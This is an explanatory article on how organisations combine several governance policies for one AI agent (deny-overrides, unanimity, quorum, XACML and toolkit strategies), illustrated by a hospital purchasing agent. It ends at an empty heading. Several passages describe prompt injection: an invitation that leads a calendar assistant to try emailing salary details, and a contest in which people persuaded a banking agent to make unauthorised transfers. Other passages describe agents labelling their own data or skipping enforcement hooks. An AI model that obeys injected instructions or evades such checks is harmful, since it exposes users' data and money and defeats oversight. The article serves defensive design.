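# Combining several governance policies for one AI agent: unanimity, hierarchy and quorum

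## What does it mean for several policies to govern one AI agent?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions, such as looking up a record, sending an email or paying a bill, and carries them out through other programs. Organisations limit agents with policies, which are sets of rules that a computer can check an action against before it happens. One agent often falls under several policies, because the organisation using it, a data protection office, the company that hosts the software and an outside bank may each have their own. These policies can give different decisions on the same action, so a further rule, fixed beforehand, combines their decisions into one before the agent acts.

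The problem is older than AI agents. Access control, the branch of computer security concerned with who may use which resource, already has standard ways to merge policies, for instance in OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0* (2013). OASIS has since drafted a successor, *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), which is a committee draft and not a ratified standard. According to the draft, the IT, human resources, legal and finance departments of a large enterprise may each manage part of its security policy. Agents make the problem harder because the language model chooses its actions as it goes along, so nobody can review them all in advance.

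### A hospital's purchasing agent

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to buy supplies. The agent is about to pay a supplier's invoice of €40,000 and attach the delivery list. The payment could fall under the policies of four policy domains, which are authorities with their own rules for what the agent may do.

| Policy domain | Rule | Decision on this payment |
|---|---|---|
| Finance office | Payments above €10,000 need approval | Approval required |
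| Data protection office | No payment may go out while the attached list contains patient names, and this one does | Deny |
| Platform operator | The agent may use the payment tool | Permit |
| Bank | Special rules start at €50,000 | Not applicable |

All four policies work as their authors intended, and the hospital still does not know whether the agent may pay.

### From proposal to payment

The language model cannot move money by itself. It produces a tool call, a structured text request that names a function and its parameters. Here, the call names the payment function and gives the supplier's account, the amount and the attachment. A program must execute the call before any money moves.

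An enforcement point is a component between the request and its execution that lets the action run or stops it. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, specifies one as a hook that fires before every tool call and makes the call wait. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it in a gateway or proxy in front of the tool server. In both designs, the enforcement point checks the action itself, not just access to data. It can stop an agent from sending the money even if the agent is allowed to read the invoice and the delivery list.

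The enforcement point then passes the request to a decision point, which evaluates the policies and returns a decision. In the design that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out, the decision point receives the name of the tool, the value of the action, the record of who delegated authority to the agent, and the origin of the instruction. The origin matters if the order to pay came from a sentence inside the invoice and not from a hospital employee. Once the decision comes back, the enforcement point runs, refuses or holds the payment, and the system records every decision.

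Many organisations have no single place where policies are combined. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes how one agent action can trigger four independent decisions: at the network firewall, at the identity provider, at a check on the device's security and at a gate for classified data. Each decision uses partial context and leaves its own record, and none is based on the agent's whole plan. The paper proposes that one decision point should combine the policies and that the existing infrastructure should only carry out the result. This is an architectural argument and other arrangements are possible, but it shows that a combining step needs all the decisions in one place before the action runs.

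### Five possible decisions

OASIS defines four decisions: permit, deny, not applicable and indeterminate. A policy returns not applicable when it has no rule for the action, as with the bank and a €40,000 payment. The result is indeterminate when a policy should apply but the decision point cannot evaluate it, for example, because the check for patient names cannot open a corrupted delivery list.

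Work on agents adds a fifth, approval required, which holds the action until a named person or group consents. Uchibeke calls it "escalate" and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls it "review", for actions that are lawful but consequential. It passes the decision to that person or group, who may refuse. If the finance director turns the invoice down, the payment stops, so it is a mistake to treat approval required as a delayed permit.

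A "not applicable" result means that a policy has no rule that applies to the action, which is easy to mistake for consent. The bank, for example, has no rule that covers the €40,000 payment, so it has not judged the payment acceptable. The difference matters once someone removes the patient names from the delivery list. In the model that OASIS describes, each rule has one effect, permit or deny, and returns "not applicable" if its condition fails. Removing the names therefore changes the data protection office's result from deny to "not applicable". The result becomes permit only if the office has also written a rule that permits lists without patient names. Whether the payment can now proceed depends on whether the hospital requires consent or only the absence of objections.

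An error is different from silence. In the bank example, the system can determine that no rule covers the payment, but when the file is corrupted, it cannot determine whether the denial applies. If the system treats the error as silence, the data protection office loses its veto whenever its software cannot read a file. If it treats the error as an ordinary denial, the payment stops, but staff may look for patient names when they should be repairing the file.

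A single setting can determine whether a policy returns indeterminate or not applicable when information is missing. In the OASIS draft, looking up a missing attribute returns an empty set of values by default, and indeterminate only if the policy's author has marked the attribute as required. Suppose the data protection rule denies any attachment whose labels include "patient data", and the labelling service is down. Under the default, the rule finds no matching label and returns not applicable. Under the stricter setting, it returns indeterminate for the same delivery list.

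How the enforcement point handles these two results is a separate choice. OASIS does not define how a basic enforcement point should respond to either, but a "deny-biased" one refuses the action. Uchibeke requires the system to fail closed, meaning that it refuses any action it cannot establish is permitted. His reference software returns a denial with a separate reason code when a request is incomplete, and in a public test such cases made up 173 of 2,419 denials. Keeping the code seems wise because it lets someone tell an incomplete request from one that a policy forbids.

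### Combining rules and deterministic precedence

A combining rule is a function that takes a list of decisions and returns one decision. If *D* is the set of five decisions and there are *n* policy domains, the rule is a function

*f* : *D*ⁿ → *D*

The hospital's input, in the order of the table above, is (approval required, deny, permit, not applicable). A rule under which any denial wins returns deny, while a rule under which any permit wins returns permit, and the agent pays. XACML's standard algorithms include both. Four domains with five possible decisions each give 5⁴ = 625 possible lists, and a complete rule returns a decision for each, including those in which two policies fail and a third has nothing that applies.

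The decision may also carry an obligation, which is a duty such as recording the payment. The OASIS definition of combining also covers obligations. An enforcement point that receives a permit with an obligation may let the action run only if it can interpret the obligation and carry it out.

Most of the rules in use rely on deterministic precedence, a ranking fixed in advance so that the same decisions always give the same result. The hospital might rank "deny" above "approval required", and "approval required" above "permit". Its staff can then test the ranking before the agent goes live, and an auditor can apply it to the recorded decisions a year later and get the same result. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed architecture for governing agents at run time, requires that conflicts between policies either have a precedence rule from the start or go to a human. A language model must never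 settle them as they arise, because nobody could audit a settlement that agents had negotiated in ordinary language.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) models a policy as a function that returns the probability of a violation, given the agent, its steps so far, the proposed next step and facts shared across the organisation's agents. The function must return the same output for identical inputs. This does not guarantee the same decisions each time a task is run, because the agent is not deterministic and can take different steps. For example, the hospital's purchasing agent might open the patient register before paying an invoice in one run but not in another, so the same invoice could have two outcomes under the same policy.

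A repeatable answer can still be wrong. The data protection office cannot read every delivery list, so suppose it uses a classifier, a program that estimates whether a text contains patient names. If the classifier misses the names in a list, the office's policy returns "not applicable", the finance director approves the amount, and the names leave the hospital. Rerunning the combining rule on the same inputs will give the same wrong answer.

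Besanson measured this in a simulated purchasing task with 50 runs of 1,000 orders each, in which orders above €50,000 needed approval and the agent was rewarded for spending as much as possible. With exact checks, no order broke the rule. When the check missed 10% of violations, an average of 2.52 violating orders per run got through. When orders were only audited afterward, the average was 26.8. A tenth of 26.8 is about 2.7, so the result mostly reflects the error rate built into the simulation and provides little evidence of how often real classifiers fail. It does illustrate that errors in the check remain a risk even when the ranking itself works perfectly.

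The problem is worse if a decision rests on attributes that the governed model itself produced. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, warns of this risk. If the purchasing agent labels its own attachment "no personal data" and the policy relies on that label, the agent has in effect decided for the data protection office.

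### Unanimity, hierarchy and quorum

Under unanimity, or a conjunctive rule, every relevant domain must permit the action, so any one of them can veto it. Besanson gives the example of a purchase that needs the requester's authorisation, the manager's approval and the release of budget by finance. He makes this "all-of" rule the default and requires an explicit declaration for an "any-of" rule, under which one qualified authority suffices, such as an emergency exception that any senior clinician can grant. For the hospital's invoice, unanimity means that the agent does not pay, whatever the platform operator permits.

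In a hierarchy, a higher policy may override a lower one or set a ceiling, which the lower policy cannot exceed. When several escalations compete, Besanson ranks regulatory sources above contractual ones, and contractual sources above operational ones. A hospital that adopted a similar order would place the data protection office's legal duty above the platform operator's general permission. The order is harder to agree on when the hospital's agent crosses into another trust zone, such as a bank's, because the bank may not accept the hospital's ranking. Each trust zone has its own shared identities, policy meanings and enforcement assumptions.

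A quorum, or *k*-of-*n*, rule requires at least *k* of *n* eligible approvers to agree, which means all of them when *k* = *n* and any one of them when *k* = 1. OASIS mentions high-value financial transactions that need approval from more than one person, each acting in a different capacity. The finance office could require approval from two of its three senior officers, provided that the system can check that both are eligible and are different people. Counting the four domains themselves as voters would be riskier, since finance and the platform operator could then outvote the office responsible for patient data.

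### Why enforcement sits outside the language model

If a hospital writes all four policies into the agent's instructions and relies on the model to obey them, the model reads them in the same context as the supplier's invoice, which may contain instructions too. Uchibeke therefore keeps the model out of the evaluation. His authorisation function takes the tool call, a signed credential that lists the agent's capabilities and limits, and a set of declared rules, then compares numbers and checks membership in lists. An attacker who persuades the model can change what the agent requests, but not the limit against which the system checks the request.

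His evidence comes from a public contest in which people tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make unauthorised transfers. Under a permissive policy, 588 of 788 attempts succeeded (74.6%). The model provided some protection, as it never made the tool call in 202 attempts. Under the most restrictive policy, none of 879 attempts succeeded, although participants in several sessions convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate.

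The contrast is less dramatic than it looks because the restrictive policy, as Uchibeke describes it, has no capabilities and a limit of $0, so it blocks everything. The evidence is also limited because participants chose which level to attack, the contest covered only banking, and Uchibeke founded the company that develops the software. The result supports the claim that persuading the model does not get a request past an external check, but it does not show how well such a check performs when it must let legitimate payments through. The specification includes the approval path that the hospital's finance office would need, but the reference software does not yet implement it.

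Surapani and colleagues give a hypothetical example. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The model follows this request and proposes to read the salary record, then send the email. The enforcement point denies both calls because the user delegated only the reading of a calendar and the calls derive from untrusted content, so it does not have to recognise the invitation as malicious.

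All of this fails if the agent can bypass the enforcement point. Uchibeke assumes that the surrounding software always calls the hook, but an attacker who controls that software can skip it. Surapani and colleagues explain that a check close to the model can use the task and its history but is easier to bypass, while a check at the service that performs the action is hard to avoid but often has only the caller's credentials. They therefore recommend several layers. For the hospital, that would mean one check beside the agent, where the decisions of all four domains can be combined, and another at the payment service, in case a request arrives by some other route.

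## How does a fixed precedence rule settle a disagreement?

Suppose the finance director has now approved the hospital's €40,000 invoice, but the delivery list still contains patient names. The platform operator permits the payment, the data protection office denies it, the finance office permits it, and the bank has no rule that applies. Whether the agent pays depends on which combining rule the hospital chose beforehand.

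The access-control standard XACML contains six basic rules of this kind, which it calls combining algorithms. The ratified text, OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), defines each algorithm with a short program and an English description, and only the program is binding.

### Six algorithms and one invoice

Deny-overrides, under which any denial wins, stops the hospital's payment. Permit-overrides, under which any permit wins, sends it.

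First-applicable goes down the list of policies and returns the first permit or deny it reaches, skipping any policy that returns not applicable. If the platform operator's policy is at the top, it returns a permit and the evaluation ends before the data protection office's policy runs. If someone moves the data protection office's policy to the top without changing the invoice or the policies themselves, its denial comes first and the payment stops.

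Only-one-applicable looks at how many policies apply to a request instead of ranking their decisions. It checks each policy's target, which is a test of whether the policy covers the request. If exactly one policy matches, the algorithm returns that policy's decision. If it finds a second match, it stops and returns indeterminate without evaluating either policy. Three policies match the hospital's invoice, so the result is indeterminate even if all three would have permitted the payment.

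The remaining two algorithms always return permit or deny. Deny-unless-permit returns permit if any policy permits, and deny otherwise. Permit-unless-deny returns deny if any policy denies, and permit otherwise. OASIS intends deny-unless-permit for cases in which a permit has priority over a denial, so it is less strict than it may sound. Under this algorithm, the hospital's payment is sent.

The table shows the results for the invoice under both precedence orders, and for two other situations. In the fourth column, the platform operator is first on the list and the check for patient names has crashed. In the last column, no policy covers the action.

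| Algorithm | Platform operator first | Data protection first | Name check fails | No policy applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Deny | Deny | Indeterminate | Not applicable |
| Permit-overrides | Permit | Permit | Permit | Not applicable |
| First-applicable | Permit | Deny | Permit | Not applicable |
| Only-one-applicable | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | Not applicable |
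| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Permit | Permit | Deny |
| Permit-unless-deny | Deny | Deny | Permit | Permit |

With the platform operator first, three of the algorithms pay the invoice, two refuse it and one returns an error.

The weakness of deny-overrides is that it can block actions needlessly. If the classifier mistakes the supplier's contact person for a patient, that error blocks a payment the finance director has approved. No number of permits can outweigh the denial, so the payment stays blocked until someone corrects the data protection office's decision.

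Permit-overrides has a worse problem in this case, because the permits and the denial concern different questions. The platform operator permitted the agent to use the payment tool but never considered patient data. Permit-overrides lets this general permission override the denial from the only authority that examined the delivery list. Deny-unless-permit has the same fault. Both algorithms make more sense when every permit is a deliberate exception, such as an emergency release signed by a senior clinician.

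Under the first-applicable rule, the order of policies in the file determines which one prevails when they disagree. This can be convenient within one office, where a single author sees the whole list and can place a narrow exception above a general rule. It is risky across several offices, because whoever maintains the list can change the outcome by reordering it, without editing any office's policy.

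Only-one-applicable fails whenever authorities legitimately overlap, which is normal for an agent with several policy domains. It could still be useful in a hospital group where each purchase should fall under exactly one site's purchasing policy, because an indeterminate result would show that two sites' policies cover the same purchase. Even there, the result depends on how people draft their policies. If the bank puts its €50,000 threshold in the target, its policy does not match a small payment. If the target instead covers all payments and the threshold is in a rule further down, the policy matches, and an otherwise clear decision by one site becomes an error.

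### When a policy cannot be evaluated

Deny-overrides and permit-overrides handle errors more carefully than the table can show. OASIS divides indeterminate into three values according to what the policy could have returned if it had worked:

- Indeterminate{D}: the policy could have denied but not permitted.
- Indeterminate{P}: the policy could have permitted but not denied.
- Indeterminate{DP}: the policy could have done either.

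Suppose the data protection policy contains only a rule that denies lists with patient names. If the name check crashes, the policy returns indeterminate{D}. The platform operator and the finance office both permit the payment. Had the check worked, the data protection policy might have denied the payment, overriding both permits, or it might not have applied, leaving the permits in effect. Deny-overrides therefore returns indeterminate{DP}, and an enforcement point that fails closed refuses the payment.

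Now suppose the name check works and finds nothing, but the platform operator's policy crashes. That policy contains only permit rules, so it returns indeterminate{P}. The finance office's policy returns permit, and no policy returns deny. Deny-overrides returns permit, because the operator's policy could not have changed the result even if it had worked. The algorithm can thus ignore an error that doesn't affect the result and still stop for one that might hide a denial.

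Permit-unless-deny has no such protection. If the name check crashes, the agent still sends the payment, because no policy has returned a denial. A supplier could get a delivery list past the data protection office by deliberately corrupting the list.

OASIS nevertheless recommends both "unless" algorithms for the top level of a policy structure, where the enforcement point needs a definite answer. For example, the hospital could group its four domains under deny-overrides and then apply deny-unless-permit to the group's result. A permit from the group would remain a permit, and a denial, an error or a "not applicable" result would become a denial. This arrangement would refuse the invoice with patient names, although deny-unless-permit applied directly to the four domains would pay it. With permit-unless-deny as the outer algorithm, a crashed check would again lead to payment.

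The hospital would also need to log the group's own result, because the outer layer returns the same decision for a crash as for a real denial.

### Obligations can depend on order when the decision does not

Under deny-overrides, the order of the policies cannot change the decision, but it can change the attached obligations. Suppose the data protection office denies the payment and attaches an obligation to notify the privacy officer. The finance office also denies it, as a duplicate invoice, and attaches an obligation to alert the accounts department. The program stops at the first denial, so the enforcement point may receive only the obligation attached to that denial.

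OASIS describes the obligations returned by deny-overrides, permit-overrides and the two "unless" algorithms as not deterministic. It also defines ordered versions of deny-overrides and permit-overrides, which must evaluate policies in the order listed. This makes the obligations repeatable, but they can still be incomplete because evaluation can end at the first denial. A duty that the hospital must always carry out, such as recording every attempt to send patient data, is safer built into the enforcement point.

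### The draft of version 4.0

OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* (committee specification draft, 18 February 2026) no longer includes only-one-applicable. Its editor, Steven Legg, removed the algorithm in a revision of 9 September 2024. The revision history doesn't include a reason, but the same revision removed targets from individual rules, and only-one-applicable depends on targets to count what applies.

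The new XACML is the XML form of ACAL, a draft language that now defines the algorithms. In that draft, OASIS also merges the parallel sets of algorithms for combining rules within a policy and for combining whole policies, and drops the legacy versions that XACML 3.0 kept for compatibility. The other five algorithms remain, along with the two ordered versions. Since the draft has not replaced the ratified standard, a hospital may still find only-one-applicable in existing products.

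### Ranking allow, escalate and deny

XACML's four decisions leave no place for approval required, which is why the case above assumed that the finance director had already consented. The ACAL draft does allow users to define their own combining algorithms. A simple one for agents puts three decisions in order of restrictiveness,

allow < escalate < deny

where "allow" means permit and "escalate" means approval required. It then returns the most restrictive decision in the list:

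*f*(*d*₁, …, *d*ₙ) = max(*d*₁, …, *d*ₙ)

Not applicable can go below allow, so that it never changes a decision that another policy has made.

Before the finance director approves the payment, the hospital's four decisions are approval required, deny, permit and not applicable. Deny is the most restrictive, so the payment stops. If staff remove the patient names, the data protection office's decision becomes not applicable. The most restrictive decision is then approval required, so the payment waits for the finance director. Once she consents, the finance office's decision becomes permit and the agent can pay. Under this rule, nobody asks her to approve a payment that another office has already vetoed.

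The maximum has three properties that make it convenient for combining policies from different places.

Taking the maximum is commutative, meaning that max(*a*, *b*) = max(*b*, *a*), so the result is the same whether the platform operator or the data protection office comes first.

Taking the maximum is associative, meaning that max(max(*a*, *b*), *c*) = max(*a*, max(*b*, *c*)). The hospital can therefore combine its own offices' decisions internally, add the platform operator's decision later, and get the same result as combining them all at once.

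A fixed precedence rule is idempotent, meaning that max(*a*, *a*) = *a*. If two servers both return the data protection office's denial, the duplicate has no effect, whereas counting one ballot twice can change who wins a vote.

All three hold because the decisions form a single ranking. Reordering, regrouping or repeating decisions in the list doesn't change which one ranks highest, so the result depends only on which decisions appear. A decision point can evaluate the four policies in parallel, combine the decisions as they arrive, and stop waiting once it has a denial.

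First-applicable is associative and idempotent, but its flaw is that it is not commutative, which is why swapping the first two offices changed the hospital's result.

Deny-overrides gives the same results as the maximum when the only decisions are permit, deny and not applicable. With errors, it can return a value that neither policy returned. For example, combining permit with indeterminate{D} gives indeterminate{DP}. The ranking of values now has two branches above not applicable, which is the lowest value. One branch contains indeterminate{D}, and the other contains indeterminate{P} with permit above it. The branches meet at indeterminate{DP}, and deny is at the top. Deny-overrides returns the lowest value that is at least as high as every input, so it keeps all three properties.

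### Does adding a policy ever weaken control?

An organisation that keeps adding policies would like to know that a new one cannot undo the old ones. Pathak and Jain (2026), in *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, state this as a theorem. Their architecture monitors the interactions of several agents and intervenes when a policy finds a violation. Each policy returns an action and a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the actions have the order

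allow < flag < quarantine < deny

When two policies examine the same event in parallel, the combined result takes the higher action and the higher score:

(*a*₁, *c*₁) ∥ (*a*₂, *c*₂) = (max(*a*₁, *a*₂), max(*c*₁, *c*₂))

It follows that a denial from any policy makes the combined action a denial, whatever else the organisation adds. The same holds lower in the ranking, because a longer list cannot have a smaller maximum:

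max(*d*₁, …, *d*ₙ, *d*ₙ₊₁) ≥ max(*d*₁, …, *d*ₙ)

Pathak and Jain also prove that the result is unique and does not depend on the order of evaluation. They assume that the actions form a finite set with a single ranking and that each policy is deterministic. If a policy relies on a language model that flags a delivery list on some runs but not others, the combined result can change even if the order of evaluation stays the same.

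The guarantee that a new policy never weakens enforcement has a further condition. Every policy in this model must return one of the four actions, and none of them means "not applicable", so a policy with no objection returns "allow".

That matters for a hospital whose enforcement point refuses any action that no policy covers. Suppose the agent tries to order office furniture and all four policies return not applicable, so the enforcement point refuses. The platform operator then adds a policy that permits furniture orders, the combined decision becomes permit, and the agent places the order. The decision has moved up the ranking, from not applicable to permit, but control is weaker in practice. The new policy is meant to grant permission, so this is not improper, but the guarantee does not cover it. The guarantee does hold if at least one existing policy already returns permit, escalate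 or deny.

The policies must also not modify the request. If the platform operator adds a component that renames the attachment's labels before the data protection office reads them, a denial can become "not applicable", and taking the maximum cannot restore the denial.

Two details of the algebra look unsafe to copy, and the first is how it combines confidence scores. If the data protection office denies with a confidence of 0.5 and the platform operator allows with a confidence of 0.99, the combined result is a denial with a confidence of 0.99. That score is the operator's confidence in allowing the action, so staff reading the record could think the denial was almost certain. Keeping the score of the policy whose action won would avoid this.

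The ranking also places quarantine below deny, even though quarantine is harsher. In the same architecture, quarantine cancels the agent's access to its tools and cuts it off from the network, while deny refuses one action. If one policy returns quarantine and another returns deny, the maximum is deny, and the combined result omits the request to isolate the agent. The architecture's separate five-level scale of interventions has quarantine at the top and does not include deny. The underlying problem is that quarantine applies to the agent, while allow, escalate and deny all apply to the same payment and can therefore share one ranking. A hospital that also wants to isolate a misbehaving agent could attach that instruction to the decision as an obligation.

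Some evidence suggests that intermediate actions are worth having. When Pathak and Jain replaced their graduated interventions with a choice between allow and deny, the share of legitimate operations that the system wrongly acted against rose from 1.1% to 8.9%. They attribute the increase to borderline cases, with confidence scores of 0.48 to 0.52, that the simpler system had to deny. The size of the effect depends on how many borderline cases their test contained, and their intermediate steps were alerts, flags and redirections, not human approval. Still, the result suggests that a combining rule with only two outcomes will turn many uncertain cases into refusals.

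### Four strategies in Microsoft's toolkit

Software for governing agents may not default to the most restrictive decision. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026) is a draft specification for part of the Agent Governance Toolkit, which checks an agent's actions against policy files before the actions run. Each rule's author gives it a whole-number priority. When policies produce competing decisions, each candidate decision has a priority and a scope, such as one agent or the whole organisation, and the toolkit offers four strategies for choosing between them.

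To apply these strategies to the invoice, suppose the platform operator's permit has priority 100 and applies only to this agent. The data protection office's denial has priority 50, the finance office's permit has priority 20, and both apply everywhere. The bank has no matching rule, so it supplies no candidate.

| Strategy | How it chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deny overrides | Any denial wins | Deny |
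| Allow overrides | Any permit wins | Allow |
| Priority first match (default) | The highest priority wins, whether it is a permit or a denial | Allow |
| Most specific wins | The narrowest scope wins, and priority breaks ties | Allow |

If the data protection office raises its priority to 200, the default strategy denies the payment and the other three results stay the same.

Microsoft describes deny overrides as the safest of the four strategies but keeps priority first match as the default for backward compatibility. A hospital that installs the toolkit with its default settings would therefore pay the invoice in this example. According to the draft's section on composing policies, a denial from any source blocks the action. That is true under deny overrides but not under the default, where a permit with priority 100 outranks a denial with priority 50.

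Priority numbers work well when one team assigns all of them. If four independent offices each assign their own, each has a reason to choose a high number, and the office that chooses the highest prevails. Priorities can also tie, since the default is 0. The specification has no tie-break for the default strategy, so the order in which the software loads the files could decide between a permit and a denial.

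File order matters when no rule matches. If the toolkit evaluates its files as one flat list, it takes the fallback action from the first file it loaded. Microsoft's *Tutorial 01 — Policy Engine* includes a strict production file that denies by default and a development file that allows by default. If both files are loaded and neither has a rule for an action, the agent is allowed to act only if the development file was loaded first. First-applicable has the same weakness, but fewer people are likely to look for it in the fallback action.

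The tutorial recommends "deny overrides" for most enterprises and "allow overrides" for organisations that forbid everything except what they explicitly permit. It suggests "most specific wins" where teams or individual agents should be able to depart from organisation-wide defaults. In its example, a permit for one agent with priority 50 overrides an organisation-wide denial with priority 100. That may suit a limit on web searches, but for patient data it would let an exception for the purchasing agent override the data protection office. However, the toolkit's separate inheritance rules protect some higher-level denials. A hospital would also need to check which scopes its version recognises, because the specification has an organisation level between tenant and agent that the tutorial's ranking leaves out.

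None of the four strategies ranks escalate between allow and deny. The toolkit's rules can allow, deny, block or audit, and audit lets the action go ahead but records it for later review. Human approval is a separate setting, and when it is on, the standard component that intercepts tool calls denies the call. The hospital would have to add the step that waits for approval itself to reproduce the ranking of allow, escalate and deny.

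The hospital would also have to select deny overrides deliberately, because in the tutorial the four strategies belong to a conflict resolver that is separate from the ordinary evaluator. The evaluator merges the rules from every folder it has loaded and follows the one with the highest priority. The choice affects the records as well as the payment. The evaluator stops at the first matching rule, so if the platform operator's permit comes first, the log won't show that the data protection office would have refused. The resolver records how many candidates it compared and whether permits and denials clashed, so the hospital can find such cases even when the permit wins.

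## What follows from requiring every domain to agree?

A conjunctive rule lets the agent act only if every relevant domain permits the action. If *P*ᵢ is the set of actions that domain *i* permits, the agent may do whatever lies in all of the sets at once:

*P*₁ ∩ *P*₂ ∩ … ∩ *P*ₙ

*One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) describes hard requirements as sets of actions: those the agent has authority to take, those the organisation can afford, and those that valid evidence supports. An action that fails one requirement is outside the intersection of these sets, however well it does on the others.

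### Does silence count as agreement?

The word "relevant" hides a choice between two versions of the rule. In the strict version, every domain on a list must permit the action. In the lenient version, no applicable domain may deny it and at least one must permit it. If *D*ᵢ is the set of actions that domain *i* denies, the lenient version allows

(*P*₁ ∪ … ∪ *P*ₙ) \ (*D*₁ ∪ … ∪ *D*ₙ)

which is everything that somebody permits and nobody denies. The two versions would give the same result if every domain permitted or denied every action. They differ because a policy can return not applicable.

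*A Rigorous Framework for Specification, Analysis and Enforcement of Access Control Policies* (Margheri, Masi and colleagues, 2016) describes FACPL, an access-control language modelled on XACML that includes both a strict and a lenient version of unanimity. The strict version, "strong consensus", returns permit only if all policies permit. The lenient version, "weak consensus", returns permit if some policies permit and none denies. Deny-overrides is also lenient.

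Suppose the finance director has approved the hospital's €40,000 invoice, and the data protection office has added a rule that permits delivery lists without patient names. The platform operator still permits the payment. The table shows how the three rules then treat the invoice.

| Rule | Names on the list | No names, bank silent | No names, bank permits | Name check crashes, bank silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
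| Strong consensus | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | Permit | Indeterminate |
| Weak consensus | Indeterminate | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Deny-overrides | Deny | Permit | Permit | Indeterminate |

In the second case, the payment is blocked only because the bank has no rule for it. If a bank writes no rules for payments below €50,000 because it has no interest in them, strong consensus blocks them all. The bank could add a rule that permits smaller payments, or the hospital could take the bank off the list for amounts below €50,000.

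The last column shows a worse flaw in weak consensus. Like permit-unless-deny, it lets the payment through when the name check crashes. Deny-overrides does not, so it is the better lenient rule for the hospital.

A hospital can also combine the two versions by naming one domain that must always permit an action and letting the others only object. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a proposed set of requirements for high-risk AI actions, has this structure. Both a root policy and an operational policy must permit the action, but an empty operational policy counts as permission. For payments, the finance office could take the root position, and the bank's silence would then not block a payment. If no policy addresses an action, the system needs another way to decide. *Tether* (2026), which describes a policy engine for monitoring agents, uses a default that the policy's author sets in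 advance.

### When a veto is not really a veto

A system that adds up scores can look like a conjunctive rule without giving anyone a veto. Suppose the hospital's four domains each score a payment from 0 to 1, where 0 is a refusal, and the agent pays if the total reaches 3. If the other three domains each give a 1, the agent pays even though the data protection office gave a 0.

Besanson works out when an action that one domain refused can still pass under a weighted sum. For each domain, he adds up the weights of all the others. A refused action can pass if the threshold is no higher than the largest of these sums, which is 3 in the hospital's case. Raising the threshold to 3.5 would restore every veto, but it would also block a payment that all four domains had scored at 0.8. He also tried 264 combinations of weights and thresholds for three controls. The worst combination admitted the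 action in 48 of the 98 possible sets of responses where at least one control had held it.

Even a rule that truly requires every domain to agree can fail if the action changes after the domains have judged it. This can happen because some controls correct an action instead of refusing it. Suppose one corrects an outdated unit price on the invoice, raising the total from €40,000 to €52,000. The bank's policy now applies, and the finance director has approved only the old total. Besanson proposes running every control again on the corrected action before it goes ahead.

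The order of repairs can also change the result. Besanson compared both orders of two repairs, one that corrects a price and one that cuts the quantity to fit a budget, and the results differed in 86 of 243 cases. He concludes that the policy itself should state the order, so that an auditor can see it.

### Conjunctive principals

Research on distributed systems has a name for the combined authority of two parties. Sheff, van Renesse and Myers (2014), in *Distributed Protocols and Heterogeneous Trust*, study networks whose participants disagree about whom to trust. They call any person, machine or other entity that can hold permissions a principal. The conjunctive principal *p* ∧ *q* has the combined authority of *p* and *q*, while the disjunctive principal *p* ∨ *q* has only the authority that both share:

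*p* ∧ *q* ≽ *p* ≽ *p* ∨ *q*

Here, ≽ means "can act for". Joining two principals increases authority, which is compatible with the fact that joining two policies reduces what the agent may do. If releasing a payment requires the combined authority of the finance office and the data protection office, either office can block it, so fewer payments go out.

Requiring agreement makes a false result harder to produce and a missing result more likely. Sheff and colleagues consider a component that waits for messages from three senders and passes on a value only if all three match. An attacker has to corrupt all three senders to make it pass on a false value, but can stop it from passing on anything by silencing one. If the component instead passes on whichever message arrives first, one corrupt sender can falsify the result, but the result is missing only if all three senders fail.

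The hospital gets the full drawback of this arrangement but only part of the benefit, because its domains check different things, whereas the three senders report the same value. An attacker who wants patient names to leave the hospital only has to fool the data protection office's classifier, since the finance office and the platform operator would permit the payment anyway. Three finance officers who each checked the same account number would give much better protection against a false one. Besanson also points out that combining controls does not detect any kind of violation that none of them checks for.

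### AgentBound

A domain may return conditions and duties as well as a decision, and a conjunctive rule has to combine those too. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a framework called AgentBound that does this for three authorities:

- Delegated authorisation covers what the agent may access and how much it may spend.
- The behavioural constitution contains the owner's signed rules, such as when the agent must ask a person.
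- The site action contract describes what the action would change at the service that carries it out, who could see the result and whether anyone could reverse it.

Each authority returns a verdict of permit, review or deny, where review corresponds to approval required. It also returns any constraints, any obligations and a record of the policy version behind the judgment. The strictest verdict wins, the action must satisfy all the constraints, and the obligations accumulate. For the hospital's invoice, the judgments might look like this:

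| Authority | Verdict | Constraint | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated authorisation | Permit | At most €60,000 | Record the payment |
| Behavioural constitution | Review | Registered suppliers only | Get the finance director's approval |
| Site action contract | Permit | At most €50,000 per transfer | Confirm the account number |
| Combined | Review | Registered suppliers, at most €50,000 per transfer | All three |

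The €40,000 payment meets the combined constraints, so it waits for the finance director's approval. Her approval fulfils an obligation but does not expand what the agent may do. If the delegation had allowed payments only up to €30,000, this one would stay blocked even after she approved it, and someone would have to change the delegation.

*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) proposes a similar scheme. Its combined policy keeps only the tools that both policies allow, takes the smaller budget, requires approval if either policy does, and collects the evidence that each requires:

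*T*₁ ∩ *T*₂, min(*B*₁, *B*₂), *h*₁ ∨ *h*₂, *E*₁ ∪ *E*₂

In both schemes, adding a policy can only shrink the agent's permissions and lengthen its list of duties. As in XACML, the list can be incomplete if evaluation stops early. FACPL avoids this with a setting called "all", which evaluates every policy.

Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark for AgentBound but have not reported results. Their framework shows how to combine the parts of a judgment, though there is no evidence yet of how well it works in practice.

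### The cost of vetoes

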